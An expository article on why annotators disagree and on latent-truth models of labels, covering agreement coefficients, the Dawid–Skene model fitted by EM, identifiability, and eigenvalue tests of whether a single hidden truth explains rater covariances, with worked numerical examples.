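# Latent-truth models of annotators and statistical tests of a single ground truth

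## Why raters disagree, and what the statistics are asked to decide

Raters often disagree when they label the same item. A rater is a person or model that assigns labels, and an item is what gets labeled, such as a text, an image or a pair of answers. A latent-truth model is a statistical model that treats each label as a noisy report of one correct answer that nobody observes. It estimates the correct answers together with each rater's accuracy. An early version dealt with medicine, where several doctors may take the same patient's history and record different things. The models later spread to machine learning, because many systems learn from examples that people have labeled and the usual training method needs one label per example.

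Whether it makes sense to look for a single correct answer depends on why the raters disagree. Suppose ten raters have to mark the comment "Whatever you say, boss" as offensive or not offensive, and six mark it offensive while four do not. Four different explanations could explain this split.

Some of the raters may have been careless, meaning that they paid too little attention to the item for their labels to reflect any judgment of it. If only two of the ten read the comment, and both found it offensive, while the other eight clicked at random and split evenly, the count would be six to four. A practitioner who knew this had happened would replace the eight careless raters.

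The comment may also be ambiguous. An item or instruction is ambiguous when it can be read in more than one way, so raters may be answering different questions. Perhaps six raters imagined a sneer at a colleague and four imagined banter between friends, and all ten would agree if they saw the rest of the conversation. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) gives one example of ambiguity in the task and one of ambiguity in the input. A rater tagging "Berlin" in "Berlin decided ..." can call it a place or an organization until the instructions specify which. A text that contains a reclaimed slur may or may not be hate speech, depending on who wrote it. The remedy for ambiguity is to rewrite the item or the instructions, or to supply the missing context.

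The majority may also be right and the minority mistaken. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) uses the "boss" comment to illustrate such a mistake. Two raters both consider sarcasm offensive, but one keeps missing it. When the minority is mistaken in this way, merging the ten labels into "offensive" discards only errors.

The last explanation is pluralism, in which raters understand the item the same way and pay attention to it but still reach different answers, none of which is an error. All ten raters recognize that the comment is sarcastic, but six think it offensive and four think it fair. New raters or clearer wording would not help. The practitioner should keep the answers separate, because merging them would record the opinion of six people as a fact about the comment.

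The six-to-four count doesn't favor any of these explanations. With suitable numbers, each gives a randomly drawn rater a 0.6 chance of marking the comment offensive. Under careless labeling, a rater might read carefully and mark it offensive with probability 0.2 and otherwise guess between the two labels, which gives 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. Under the mistaken-minority explanation, each rater might catch the sarcasm with probability 0.6. Ten independent raters would then split six to four about a quarter of the time, whichever explanation is true. A thousand more raters would make the estimate of 0.6 more precise but wouldn't show which explanation is true.

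Reading the items gives some evidence of why raters disagree. Sandri, Leonardelli and colleagues (2023), in *Why Don't You Do It Right?*, took 1,518 English tweets on which five raters had split three to two over offensiveness, and a trained linguist assigned each tweet the most probable cause of the split. The linguist attributed 996 to subjectivity, 302 to ambiguity, 218 to missing information and 2 to sloppy labeling. These counts are weaker support for pluralism than they appear, because the linguist inferred the causes from the text without asking the raters. The subjectivity category included "personal bias", which the linguist inferred when a tweet touched a divisive topic. About 40% of all the tweets the team examined received more than one cause, and a second linguist who labeled a sample of 200 agreed only moderately with the first. Sloppiness was rare partly because the project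 that collected the labels had already screened out poor raters. The scheme also has no category for an attentive rater who understood the tweet and was wrong, so the counts don't measure how common such raters are.

The same raters' labels on other items provide more evidence. Researchers arrange the labels in a table with a row for each rater and a column for each item, leaving a cell empty where a rater did not see an item. If many comments split six to four, it matters whether the same four people dissent every time or the dissenters change from comment to comment, and we can't tell which from the column for "Whatever you say, boss" alone.

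A hidden (or latent) variable is a quantity in the model but not in the data. Here one can picture it as an extra, unobserved row of the table that holds the correct label of every item. A single-truth model has one such row, which every rater reports with error. In the best-known version, the Dawid–Skene model of 1979, each rater has their own error rates. A multiple-truth model has several hidden rows, and different groups of raters report different ones.

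### Agreement coefficients

Many projects never fit a model of either kind. They report a coefficient of agreement, often Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960. Cohen's objection to simply counting matches, as *A Re-analysis of Repeatability and Reproducibility in the Ames-USDOE-FBI Study* (2022) explains, was that some matches are luck. Kappa subtracts the luck:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

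P_o is the share of items on which two raters gave the same label. P_e is the share on which they would match by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. If both raters mark half of all comments offensive, P_e is 0.5. If they match on 82% of comments, kappa is (0.82 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.64. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

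*The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) argues that high chance-corrected agreement is neither necessary nor sufficient for good labels. It is not necessary because kappa depends on how common each label is. Two raters who are each right 90% of the time, with independent errors, match on 82% of items. When the two labels are equally common, kappa is 0.64, as above. When 95% of items belong to one category, the raters are just as accurate and still match on 82%, but chance agreement rises to 76% and kappa falls to about 0.25. (The paper gives −0.053 for the skewed case because it uses the 90% accuracy in place of the agreement rate and calculates chance agreement from the true 95-to-5 mix of items, although raters with these error rates would split their own labels 86 to 14. Its point holds after both corrections.) The same problem occurs in real projects.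 In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), two raters scored the form of summaries of legal issues and gave nearly everything a 4 or a 5. They matched exactly 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than one point, yet kappa was −0.11.

High agreement is not sufficient either, since two raters who make the same mistake agree. Two raters who always give the wrong answer to a yes-or-no question have a kappa of 1. In a project that marked names in text, some names were hard for everyone, so raters tended to miss the same ones, which raised the agreement score.

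So a low kappa can come from any of the four explanations or from a lopsided mix of labels, and raters who make the same mistakes can still have a high kappa. Kappa also compares raters only in pairs, and it doesn't show which of the two is better or which items' labels deserve confidence.

Passonneau and Carpenter instead fit the Dawid–Skene model. They asked crowd workers to choose the dictionary sense of a word in a sentence, using 45 English words and up to 25 raters per sentence. On 20 of those words, trained raters had earlier scored below 0.5 on Krippendorff's alpha, a close relative of kappa. Yet for 42 of the 45 words, the model gave 80% of its inferred labels a probability above 0.99. The model can therefore produce confident labels even when raters agree weakly, but its probabilities depend on the assumption that every sentence has exactly one right sense.

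### One hidden variable and one correct answer

People who write about a "single ground truth" often conflate two claims. The statistical claim is that one hidden variable, along with the raters' error rates, reproduces the labels in the table. The subject-matter claim is that each item has one correct answer. Neither claim implies the other, and even when both are true, the hidden variable might not be the correct answer.

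A medical example shows how far the hidden variable can be from the correct answer. In *Insights into Latent Class Analysis*, Pepe and Janes (2005) fitted a single-truth model to three yes-or-no hearing tests on 666 subjects, treating the tests as raters. The model has seven free parameters, the data have seven free frequencies, and the fit was exact. Yet the model estimated that 54% of subjects had hearing impairment, while an independent reference measure put the figure at 42%. Based on the model's estimates, a subject would count as impaired when at least two tests were positive, but that rule wrongly flagged 42% of the unimpaired subjects and missed 30% of the impaired ones. The three tests tended to err together, and the model could represent shared error only as truth. Pepe and Janes also object, more basically, that researchers use these models to estimate how accurately a test detects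 a disease when the disease has no clinical definition, so it is unclear what the estimated accuracy measures.

With labels, the same gap can arise without correlated mistakes. For the verb "meet", one of the words Passonneau and Carpenter studied, the trained rater chose the sense "fill or meet a want or need" in 19% of cases while the crowd's most popular choice was "satisfy a condition or restriction". The next version of the dictionary dropped the sense that the crowd had preferred. Agreement among raters could not have established that the two senses were worth separating. Anthropologists are more open about this. *Cultural consensus theory* describes a model with a single answer key, which holds the "culturally appropriate or correct answers". When that model fits, it is evidence that people share a belief, but the belief may be false.

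A single hidden variable can also fit the labels badly when every item has one correct answer. Another of Chew and colleagues' illustrations is the claim that vitamin D deficiency can increase the risk of bone fractures. A rater with medical knowledge marks it true, a rater without it marks it false, and each gives the same answer when asked again. If there were many such claims and the lay raters were wrong about the same ones, the labels would form two stable groups, which a single variable would fit badly.

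Whether the merged label is a sound training target depends on the subject-matter claim. A classifier trained on the merged label for "Whatever you say, boss" learns that the comment is offensive, and every output that matches the four dissenters counts as an error. That is arbitrary unless the four were mistaken. The same holds for a reward model, which learns from human comparisons to score a language model's answers and whose scores are then used to train the language model. Some projects use the proportion 0.6 as the target instead of the majority label, but what that proportion measures still depends on why the raters disagreed. If eight raters clicked at random, 0.6 mostly reflects random clicking, and if the comment was ambiguous, it averages the answers to two different questions.

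*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis in which raters disagreed on over 30% of the examples in two preference datasets, and pure rater error accounted for fewer than a quarter of those cases. Major public preference datasets nevertheless carry a single label per comparison, either because only one rater saw it or because the builders merged the labels. Statistical tests could show whether one hidden variable accounts for the labels in such a dataset, but deciding whether the outvoted raters were wrong takes some knowledge of the items and of the raters' reasons.

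### Human label variation and its critics

Plank (2022), in *The “Problem” of Human Label Variation*, proposed "human label variation" as a common name for plausible variation in labels, which earlier work had called disagreement, hard cases or human uncertainty. Plank avoids "disagreement" because it implies that two views cannot both hold, and distinguishes this variation from errors, which have causes such as slips of attention. The variation may come from an ambiguous item, an uncertain rater, a real difference of opinion or a question with several right answers. Plank also urges researchers to publish every rater's labels instead of the merged ones. None of the models described above can be fitted without the individual labels.

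For the ten raters, though, the term covers both ambiguity and pluralism, which a practitioner would treat differently. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* states that variation from task ambiguity and subjectivity "cannot and should not be eliminated". This is hard to accept for "Berlin decided ...", where one line in the instructions would end the disagreement without suppressing anyone's opinion. Plank's definition also assumes that raters usually give their best judgment, and Plank describes separating errors from signal as an open problem.

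In *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024) criticize both the old practice of merging labels and parts of the "perspectivist" research that wants to preserve disagreement. They object that the old practice treats dissenters as biased or inept. In statistics, "bias" means distance from an expected value, here the average label, while in everyday use it means prejudice. A rater from the community that a comment targets may be far from the average because they know more about the comment than the other raters do, and the average may then reflect the others' prejudice. This complicates the "mistaken minority" explanation, since the majority can just as well be mistaken.

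They also reject the idea that only subjective tasks produce disagreement. Raters disagree about whether one sentence follows from another, and about whether a picture of a bird counts as a bird. The framing of the question also affects their labels. In an experiment that Fleisig and colleagues describe, raters judged either whether an outfit matched a description or whether it broke a dress code based on that description. Raters were less willing to find a violation than to find the features that constituted it. Two raters who make different guesses about what their labels are for could differ in the same way, and their disagreement would look like a difference of values in the table.

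Perspectivist studies often assume that demographic groups explain the disagreement, but the evidence that Fleisig and colleagues collect is mixed at best. One study of hate speech found that gender, age, education and sexual orientation, each taken alone, did not predict raters' labels effectively. Another found that race mattered while gender and education did not, and that raters' social media use and their opinions on whether toxic content is a problem improved predictions a great deal. A researcher who finds no difference between men and women and concludes that the raters share one standard may have compared the wrong groups.

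Fleisig and colleagues argue that an item can lack a ground truth for two reasons: the task is underspecified (ambiguity), or reasonable people who fully understand it hold different opinions (pluralism). Even where opinions may differ, some answers are unreasonable. A painting of a bird can reasonably be labeled "painting" or "bird", but not "cat". The limits of reasonable disagreement are much harder to set for offensiveness, and they want project designers to state these limits openly instead of leaving them to a majority vote.

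They concede that a project that keeps every label also keeps those produced by spam and inattention, which are common. They suggest that projects stop screening raters by whether they agree with others. A project can instead include control items on which no reasonable person would disagree, or show raters the same item twice and check whether they agree with themselves. Either check can expose some careless raters without penalizing a minority opinion, though an attentive rater who is consistently mistaken about the harder items would pass both.

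## The Dawid–Skene model: estimating accuracy and truth together

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate the error rates of clinicians who record patients' answers when nobody knows the true answers. Their method works for questions with any number of possible answers, and it estimates the probability that each one is the patient's true answer.

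Skene soon helped apply such a method to medical judgments. In *Assessment of fitness for surgical procedures and the variability of anaesthetists' judgments*, Wilson, Williams and colleagues (1980) gave ten anaesthetists data on 200 patients and asked how fit each patient was for an elective operation. They used kappa to identify clusters of anaesthetists who agreed well with one another, and maximum likelihood to estimate each patient's "true" fitness category. The second method assumes that every patient has one true category, so it produced an estimate for each patient even though the anaesthetists fell into clusters.

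### The parts of the model

Suppose there are K possible labels. The first unknown is the class prior π_k, the share of items whose correct label is k. If 30% of comments are truly offensive, the prior for "offensive" is 0.3.

Each rater also has a confusion matrix, a table with one row for each correct label and one column for each label the rater might give. The entry θ_j(k, l) is the probability that rater j gives label l when the correct label is k. A perfect rater has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. *Comparing Bayesian Models of Annotation* (Paun, Carpenter and colleagues, 2018) estimated these matrices for players of Phrase Detectives, an online game where people mark how phrases in a text refer to things. One good player correctly labeled 96% of the phrases that introduced something new, but only 72% of those that described a property, labeling another 21% of those as "new".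 A player who had confessed to spamming chose "new" at least 92% of the time, whatever the correct label was.

The model's main assumption is conditional independence, which means that once we know an item's correct label, knowing one rater's label doesn't help us predict another's. If "Whatever you say, boss" is truly offensive and two raters each notice this with probability 0.8, both notice it with probability 0.64. The assumption fails if the sarcasm is hard to hear, because then if one rater misses it, the next is more likely to miss it too.

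Under this assumption we can write down the probability of the whole table of labels. Let y_ij be the label that rater j gave item i. The likelihood is

L = ∏_i Σ_k π_k ∏_j θ_j(k, y_ij)

where the last product runs over the raters who labeled item i. For each item, we suppose that the correct label is k, multiply the probabilities of the labels that the raters gave, weight the result by how common k is, and add up over all k. Multiplying across items then gives L. Maximum likelihood estimation means choosing the priors and confusion matrices that make L as large as possible.

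### One item by hand

If we knew the confusion matrices, we could find an item's correct label with one line of arithmetic. Suppose yes and no are equally common, and three raters have accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, the same for both labels. The first rater answers yes and the other two answer no.

The first rater's yes is 0.9 / 0.1 = 9 times as likely if the answer is yes as it is if the answer is no. The second rater's no is 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25 times as likely, and the third rater's is 0.4 / 0.6 = 0.667 times as likely. The odds for yes are

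9 × 0.25 × 0.667 = 1.5

so the probability of yes is 1.5 / 2.5 = 0.60. The outvoted rater wins, because one label from someone who is right nine times in ten is stronger evidence than two labels from the weaker raters.

The prior can reverse this. If only 30% of items are truly yes, we multiply the odds by 0.3 / 0.7, which lowers them to 0.64 and the probability of yes to 0.39. A "new" label from the spammer in Phrase Detectives multiplies the odds by a number close to 1, because that player is about equally likely to give it whatever the correct label is.

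### Expectation–maximization

In practice we know neither the accuracies nor the correct labels, but either would be easy to estimate if we knew the other. Expectation–maximization (EM) therefore alternates between estimating the labels from the accuracies and estimating the accuracies from the labels. It needs a starting guess for the labels, usually each item's vote shares. If six of ten raters marked the "boss" comment offensive, EM starts by giving that comment a 0.6 probability of being offensive.

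The maximization step treats these probabilities as fractional items. Let q_i(k) be the current probability that item i's correct label is k, and let N be the number of items. The updates are

π_k = (1/N) Σ_i q_i(k)

θ_j(k, l) = Σ_{i: y_ij = l} q_i(k) / Σ_i q_i(k)

where both sums in the second formula cover only the items that rater j labeled. Say that a rater has labeled four comments whose current probabilities of being offensive are 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, and has marked the first two offensive. The comments contain 2.0 offensive items in expectation, and the rater caught 0.9 + 0.6 = 1.5 of them. The estimated chance that this rater catches an offensive comment is therefore 0.75.

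The expectation step then recalculates every item's probabilities using the new error rates:

q_i(k) = π_k ∏_j θ_j(k, y_ij) / Σ_m π_m ∏_j θ_j(m, y_ij)

This is the calculation from the three-rater example, extended to any number of labels. The algorithm repeats the two steps until the estimates stop changing. Raters who often agree with the probable answers gain weight, which changes the probable answers and, in turn, the weights.

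EM, which Dawid and Skene called "slow but sure", never lowers the likelihood from one pass to the next, but it can stop at a local maximum that is not the highest. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (Ibrahim, Kargas and colleagues, 2019) reports an example with trained classifiers as raters. Each classifier labelled a random half of the items in Adult, a dataset with two labels. Majority voting got 16% of the items wrong. EM started from the majority vote got 75% wrong, which is worse than guessing at random, while EM from a better starting point got 16% wrong. On five sets of labels from human crowd workers, however, EM started from the majority vote beat majority voting every time, with error rates of 12% against 21% on one set and 16% against 27% on another. Whether the majority vote is a good enough starting point depends on the data, and a practitioner can check by running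 EM from several starting points.

### Later versions

The Dawid–Skene model estimates a separate confusion matrix for each rater. Each matrix contains many numbers, and a rater who has labelled twenty items provides little evidence about them. Several methods dealt with this problem by 2018, when Paun and colleagues compared six models on four datasets.

The simplest model gives all raters one shared confusion matrix, while the original Dawid–Skene model estimates a separate matrix for each rater. A hierarchical version falls between the two. It treats the raters as draws from a population and pulls the estimates for raters with few labels toward the population average. The other three models were MACE, which replaces each rater's matrix with a spamming rate and a favorite spam label, and two that include item difficulty.

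Models that allowed raters to differ were usually more accurate. On 800 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, Dawid–Skene matched expert labels 92% of the time and the hierarchical version 93%, compared with 90% for majority voting and 89% for the shared-matrix model. On Phrase Detectives, Dawid–Skene reached 94% and majority voting 88%. On the two smallest datasets, the choice of model made little or no difference.

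Experts disagree too, so their labels are an uncertain standard for judging the models. Paun and colleagues therefore also tested how well each model predicted labels that they had held back. On this test, estimating a separate matrix for each rater could make predictions worse. One dataset had 34 raters and three possible labels, so Dawid–Skene had to estimate 204 error rates from 1,770 labels. It overfitted, treating chance patterns in the data as traits of the raters, and predicted the held-back labels worse than the model that treated all the raters as interchangeable.

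The hierarchical version did poorly on Phrase Detectives, where it matched only 89% of the expert labels. Paun and colleagues attribute this to two groups of players who differed in skill. A handful of very good players produced most of the labels and a large number of much weaker ones produced the rest, so a single population average suited neither group. All six models assume one correct label per item, so the comparison could only show which model recovers that label best.

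### What the data can determine

EM always produces estimates, but other parameter values may fit the data equally well. A model is identifiable if unlimited data would determine its parameters uniquely. A small case shows what identifiability requires.

Take the three raters from before, with accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, but pretend that we don't know these figures. All we can observe is how often the raters agree. The first and second agree on 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of items, the first and third on 58%, and the second and third on 56%. Define a rater's edge as twice their accuracy minus one, so that guessing gives an edge of 0 and perfection gives 1. If errors are independent, then for any two raters

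2 × agreement rate − 1 = edge of one × edge of the other

The three agreement rates give products of 0.48, 0.16 and 0.12. Multiplying the two products that involve the first rater and dividing by the third gives 0.48 × 0.16 / 0.12 = 0.64, which is the square of the first rater's edge. We therefore recover an edge of 0.8 and an accuracy of 0.9 without seeing any correct answers.

Two raters would not have been enough. An agreement rate of 74% gives a single product, 0.48, which fits accuracies of 0.9 and 0.8 but also 0.98 and 0.75. Medical researchers have met the same limit, and *Measuring the reliability of clinical data* argues for using three observers where a definitive diagnosis can be too risky or costly to obtain routinely. The third rater also has to do better or worse than chance, because if they guess, two of the products are zero and the calculation fails.

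The full model lets accuracy differ between labels, so it has more unknowns. With two labels and two raters, it has five unknowns, but the data provide only three free frequencies. With three raters there are seven of each, which is why the hearing-test model of Pepe and Janes fitted exactly. Testing the fit requires at least four raters, so that there are more free frequencies than unknowns.

Even with enough raters, we can't determine from the data which hidden label is which. If we swap yes and no in the hidden row and change the accuracies to 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, every agreement rate stays the same. With K labels there are K! such relabelings, all with the same likelihood. Paun and colleagues dealt with this by matching the hidden labels to a few expert-labeled items per class. Without expert labels, the usual solution is to assume that raters are right more often than not. This assumption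 is harmless when the task is spotting a cat in a picture, but if most raters share a misconception, the model will infer the misconception as the true label and assign low accuracies to the better-informed raters.

Shared errors distort the estimates even when they are less common than that. Suppose that the second and third raters make some of the same mistakes, so that they agree on 62% of items instead of 56%, while their accuracies stay at 0.8 and 0.6. The calculation above now gives the first rater an accuracy of 0.78 (too low) and the second 0.92 (too high). On the item where the first rater says yes and the others say no, the answer changes from yes with probability 0.60 to no with probability 0.86. We could not detect the problem from the three agreement rates, because the wrong accuracies reproduce them exactly.

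### Guarantees for many labels

Identifiability is harder to prove for more than two labels. In *Crowdsourcing via Annotator Co-occurrence Imputation and Provable Symmetric Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, Ibrahim and Fu (2021) recount that researchers first proved it in special cases such as two labels. Later work covered any number of labels by using triples of raters. For each triple, a three-way table, or tensor, records how often each combination of three labels occurs. Under suitable conditions, this table breaks down into the class prior and the confusion matrices in only one way, apart from the relabeling. But the table has many cells, and few items may have labels from all three raters.

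Ibrahim and colleagues therefore used pairs. Let R be the table of how often raters m and n give each combination of labels. With each confusion matrix written so that its columns stand for the correct labels, the model implies

R = A_m D A_nᵀ

where A_m and A_n are the two confusion matrices, D has the class prior on its diagonal, and ᵀ means that rows and columns change places. Estimating a table for three raters to a given precision takes at least about K times as many jointly labeled items as estimating a table for two.

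But pairs carry less information. With two labels, they always leave one unknown undetermined, no matter how many raters there are. Ibrahim and colleagues make up for the missing information by assuming that each label has a specialist, a rater who uses that label only when it is correct. A specialist for "threat" may miss many threats, but every comment they mark as one is a threat. The way another rater labeled those same comments then gives us the part of that rater's confusion matrix that concerns threats. If the specialists share enough items with the other raters, the method recovers all the matrices up to relabeling. The theorem also allows for slightly imperfect specialists and tables that come from limited data.

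They also prove a result that requires only near-specialists, but it needs two separate groups of raters, each with near-specialists for every label. Ibrahim and Fu consider this hard to satisfy in practice and show that a single such group among all the raters is enough, provided one can fill in the tables for pairs of raters who never labeled the same items.

These results are useful for comparing raters because they give conditions under which a sparse table of labels is enough to determine each rater's accuracy, even when no correct answers are known. But every proof assumes that a Dawid–Skene process produced the labels, with one correct label per item and independent errors. The theorems therefore guarantee that we can find the hidden answers if they exist, but don't provide a way to test whether they exist.

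### Certainty without a single answer

Whatever labels it receives, the model returns a probability for each possible correct answer, and with many raters one of these probabilities is usually close to 1. Suppose that 100 raters label a comment, each with an accuracy of 0.6, and that 60 mark it offensive while 40 do not. Each "offensive" label multiplies the odds by 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5 and each "not offensive" label divides them by 1.5. Forty labels on each side cancel, which leaves

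1.5²⁰ ≈ 3,300

The odds that the comment is offensive are about 3,300 to 1, a probability of 0.9997. With ten raters and a split of six to four, the odds would be only 1.5² = 2.25 to 1, a probability of 0.69. The same proportion of raters found the comment offensive in both cases, so the difference comes only from the number of raters.

The calculation is correct if the comment has one right answer and each rater has an independent 0.6 chance of finding it. Suppose instead that there is no right answer. On every comment, 60% of people sincerely hold one view and 40% hold the other, and who holds which view varies from comment to comment. A random rater then gives the more popular label with probability 0.6, independently of the others. The table of labels has the same distribution as before, so the model fits just as well, estimates an accuracy of 0.6 for everyone, and assigns equally high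 probabilities to its labels. A high probability is therefore evidence that a label is correct only if we already assume that the comment has a correct label.

A single-truth model can fit data from annotators who split into two fixed camps. If the same 40 people disagreed with the same 60 on every comment, a model with two labels would reproduce the table perfectly by giving the 60 an accuracy of 1 and the 40 an accuracy of 0. The model fits poorly only if the camps agree on some comments and disagree on others.

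The near-certain word senses that Passonneau and Carpenter obtained from weakly agreeing raters are open to the same doubt. A more recent example is Kohli (2026), *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, which mainly measured how many raters per item a language model needs to learn how people's labels spread. The main experiments used 3,113 pairs of sentences, each with 100 judgments of whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or neither. With about 10 labels per item, the trained model came close to the proportions in which people chose each label, but it needed about 20 to 50 to learn which items divided people.

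Those data don't record which rater gave which label, so Kohli tested Dawid–Skene on two other datasets. Both consist of conversations that raters marked safe or unsafe. In DICES-990, 172 raters gave 40% of the possible rater–conversation labels across 990 conversations, with 58 to 75 raters per conversation. In DICES-350, 123 raters gave 94% of the possible labels. With both datasets, Kohli could check whether missing labels were to blame for any poor result.

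Kohli drew 3, 5, 10 or 20 labels per conversation, turned them into training targets using either raw proportions or Dawid–Skene probabilities, and compared both with the proportions among all of the conversation's raters. Dawid–Skene gave one label a probability above 0.99 for 92% of the conversations in DICES-990 and for 98% in DICES-350. With 10 labels per conversation in DICES-350, its output was 13 times as far from the full proportions as the raw proportions were (4.29 against 0.32 on KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are). KL divergence is very sensitive to near-zero probabilities, but the raw proportions were also closer on a bounded measure (0.014 against 0.107). On DICES-990, going from 3 to 20 labels reduced the distance for Dawid–Skene only from 2.92 to 2.62, while the distance for raw proportions fell from 2.19 to 0.08.

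Kohli adds three caveats. The comparison uses raw proportions as its standard, so it would penalize Dawid–Skene for finding a truer answer underneath them. The test used only the basic model. Both datasets have only two labels, which gives the model less information for separating kinds of error. The first caveat matters most. Raw proportions from a sample are bound to approach those of the whole as the sample grows, so they were almost certain to score better. The comparison does show how completely the model removes a division of opinion from the training target. Kohli regards that division as legitimate disagreement, but the comparison doesn't rule out that some of it was carelessness or confusion.

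According to the estimated confusion matrices, raters marked a conversation unsafe 78% to 83% of the time when the model's hidden label was "unsafe", but marked it safe only 50% to 61% of the time when the hidden label was "safe". Kohli's interpretation is that the model wrongly treated legitimate disagreement as incompetence. The figures also suggest that the hidden variable was tracking something other than safety, perhaps whether a conversation was "contested" or "clearly unsafe", because conversations in the "safe" class split the raters roughly in half. If we take 0.55 and 0.80 as typical values, the model predicts that about 45 of 100 raters will mark a safe conversation unsafe, and that 80 will mark an unsafe one unsafe. If 60 raters mark a conversation unsafe, that is closer to 45, and with equal priors the odds are about 380 to 1 that the conversation is safe, even though most raters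 marked it unsafe.

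## Testing whether one hidden truth accounts for the labels

The Dawid–Skene model returns a hidden answer for every item, whether or not the item has one. To test the assumption that each item has one answer, we need a consequence of it that the labels could contradict. For yes-or-no labels, one such consequence concerns how often pairs of raters agree.

### What one truth implies

Code yes as +1 and no as −1, and suppose that the two true answers are equally common and that each rater is equally accurate on both. Every rater then says yes half the time, so the labels average zero, and the covariance of two raters' labels is twice their agreement rate minus one. If errors are independent, this equals the product of the two raters' edges, as in the last section, where a rater's edge, a, was twice their accuracy minus one:

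cov(i, j) = a_i a_j

Take four raters. A and B have an accuracy of 0.9 and C and D have an accuracy of 0.8, so their edges are 0.8, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.6. The covariance is 0.64 for A and B, 0.36 for C and D, and 0.48 for each mixed pair. Now multiply covariances that together involve all four raters:

cov(A, B) × cov(C, D) = 0.64 × 0.36 = 0.2304

cov(A, C) × cov(B, D) = 0.48 × 0.48 = 0.2304

The two results match because each is the product of the same four edges. This holds whatever the accuracies are, so we can check it without knowing them or any correct answer. In matrix terms, the off-diagonal covariances have rank one, so apart from the diagonal, each row is a multiple of every other.

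Suppose instead that A and B report one truth while C and D report another, and that the two truths have a correlation of 0.5, so they agree on 75% of items. The covariances within each pair stay at 0.64 and 0.36. Each mixed covariance is multiplied by the correlation between the truths, which halves it to 0.24. The first product is still 0.2304 but the second falls to 0.0576, so no set of four accuracies could produce these covariances with a single truth.

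The test can detect a second truth only if we compare the right products. If A and B follow one truth and C and D follow another, cov(A, C) × cov(B, D) still equals cov(A, D) × cov(B, C), because all four covariances are between raters who follow different truths. Each truth must also have two raters following it. If only D follows the other truth, all of D's covariances halve, so every product halves and the products remain equal. Jaffe, Fetaya and colleagues (2015) proved in *Unsupervised Ensemble Learning with Dependent Classifiers* that the equality holds whenever three or more of the four raters belong to the same group. If D is 80% accurate on its own truth, a single-truth model would give it an edge of 0.3, which is an accuracy of 65%, so D looks exactly like a poor rater.

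The rank-one property holds even when the classes are unbalanced. Parisi, Strino and colleagues (*Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data*, 2013) showed that when an annotator's accuracy differs between the two labels, the average of the two accuracies replaces the single accuracy in the formula. Every covariance is also multiplied by 1 − b², where b is the difference between the share of items whose true label is yes and the share whose true label is no. Because this factor is the same for every covariance, the equality still holds.

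Parisi and colleagues also analyzed the case where some raters form a "cartel" that aims at a different target in order to mislead. The covariance matrix then has rank two, and its entries follow the same formula as in our two-truth example. They present it as an advantage that their method of combining labels ignores a cartel whose target is unrelated to the truth, provided the honest raters carry more weight overall. But the method would also ignore a minority with its own sincere view, because the mathematics is the same in both cases.

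### The eigenvalue test

Anthropologists were using the rank-one property decades earlier. Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986), in *Culture as Consensus*, wanted to recover a culture's answers to a set of questions when the researcher doesn't know them. In their model, each question has one answer that holds for the whole culture. Informant i knows it with probability D_i, called the informant's competence, and otherwise guesses evenly among the L options. Two informants therefore give the same answer with probability

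D_i D_j + (1 − D_i D_j) / L

We can observe how often two informants' answers match, so we can solve for D_i D_j, the product of their competences. With two options, competence is the same as the edge, and the product is twice the match rate minus one. Each pair of informants gives one such equation. Romney and colleagues fit all the equations together with a factor analysis, which expresses a matrix as a sum of a few patterns, or factors. The eigenvalue of each factor measures how much of the matrix it accounts for. If there is one truth, a single factor should account for everything except sampling noise, and each informant's loading on that factor is their competence.

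The test requires all the loadings on the first factor to be positive, and the first eigenvalue to be several times as large as the second, with the remaining ones small and slowly declining. In one trial, 41 students answered 40 true-or-false questions of general knowledge. The eigenvalues were 13.95, 2.71, 2.28, 2.06 and 1.96, so the first was about five times the second. The students' estimated competences correlated at 0.93 with their actual scores. The method recovered the right answer to 39 of the 40 questions. It got the other one wrong, even though the data passed the test, because most of the students believed that an actor named Burton had played Spartacus.

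A second application, in Guatemala, covered two questions about the same 27 diseases, and only the answers to the first fit a single factor. When 24 people sorted the diseases into contagious and not contagious, the first factor accounted for 69% of the variance and the next for 8%. When 23 people sorted them by whether they needed hot or cold medicine, the first two factors accounted for 23% and 20%, and 11 people had negative loadings on the first. To check for two cultures, Romney and colleagues analyzed the 12 people with positive loadings separately, but that group's answers didn't fit a single factor either. They concluded that the informants shared no coherent belief about hot and cold.

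That conclusion goes a little further than the test supports. They themselves say a failure can mean that the questions don't belong to a domain the culture defines, that the informants lack common knowledge of it, or that "something else has gone wrong". The second explanation covers both separate camps and widespread guessing.

When camps of annotators are completely opposed, a single-truth model fits the table perfectly but gives the smaller camp negative loadings. The table fails the test only because the test requires positive loadings.

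### Where three to one comes from, and what it misses

Practitioners usually say that the first eigenvalue should be at least three times the second, a convention that users adopted later and that the model does not imply. Romney and colleagues wrote "several times" rather than three, and their two successful examples had ratios of about 5 and 9. The documentation of *Romney*, an R package that reproduces the classical analysis, also says only that the first eigenvalue should be "much larger".

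The two-truth example passes it. If we put each rater's squared edge on the diagonal, the matrix is

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| B | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| C | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| D | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.36 |

The matrix's eigenvalues are about 1.56 and 0.44, a ratio of 3.5, and all the loadings on the first factor are positive. In practice we wouldn't know the squared edges on the diagonal. If we fill the diagonal with the values that let one factor best fit the other entries, which is closer to what Romney and colleagues do, the ratio rises to 5.5. This fit underestimates the accuracy of C and D, giving 69% instead of 80%.

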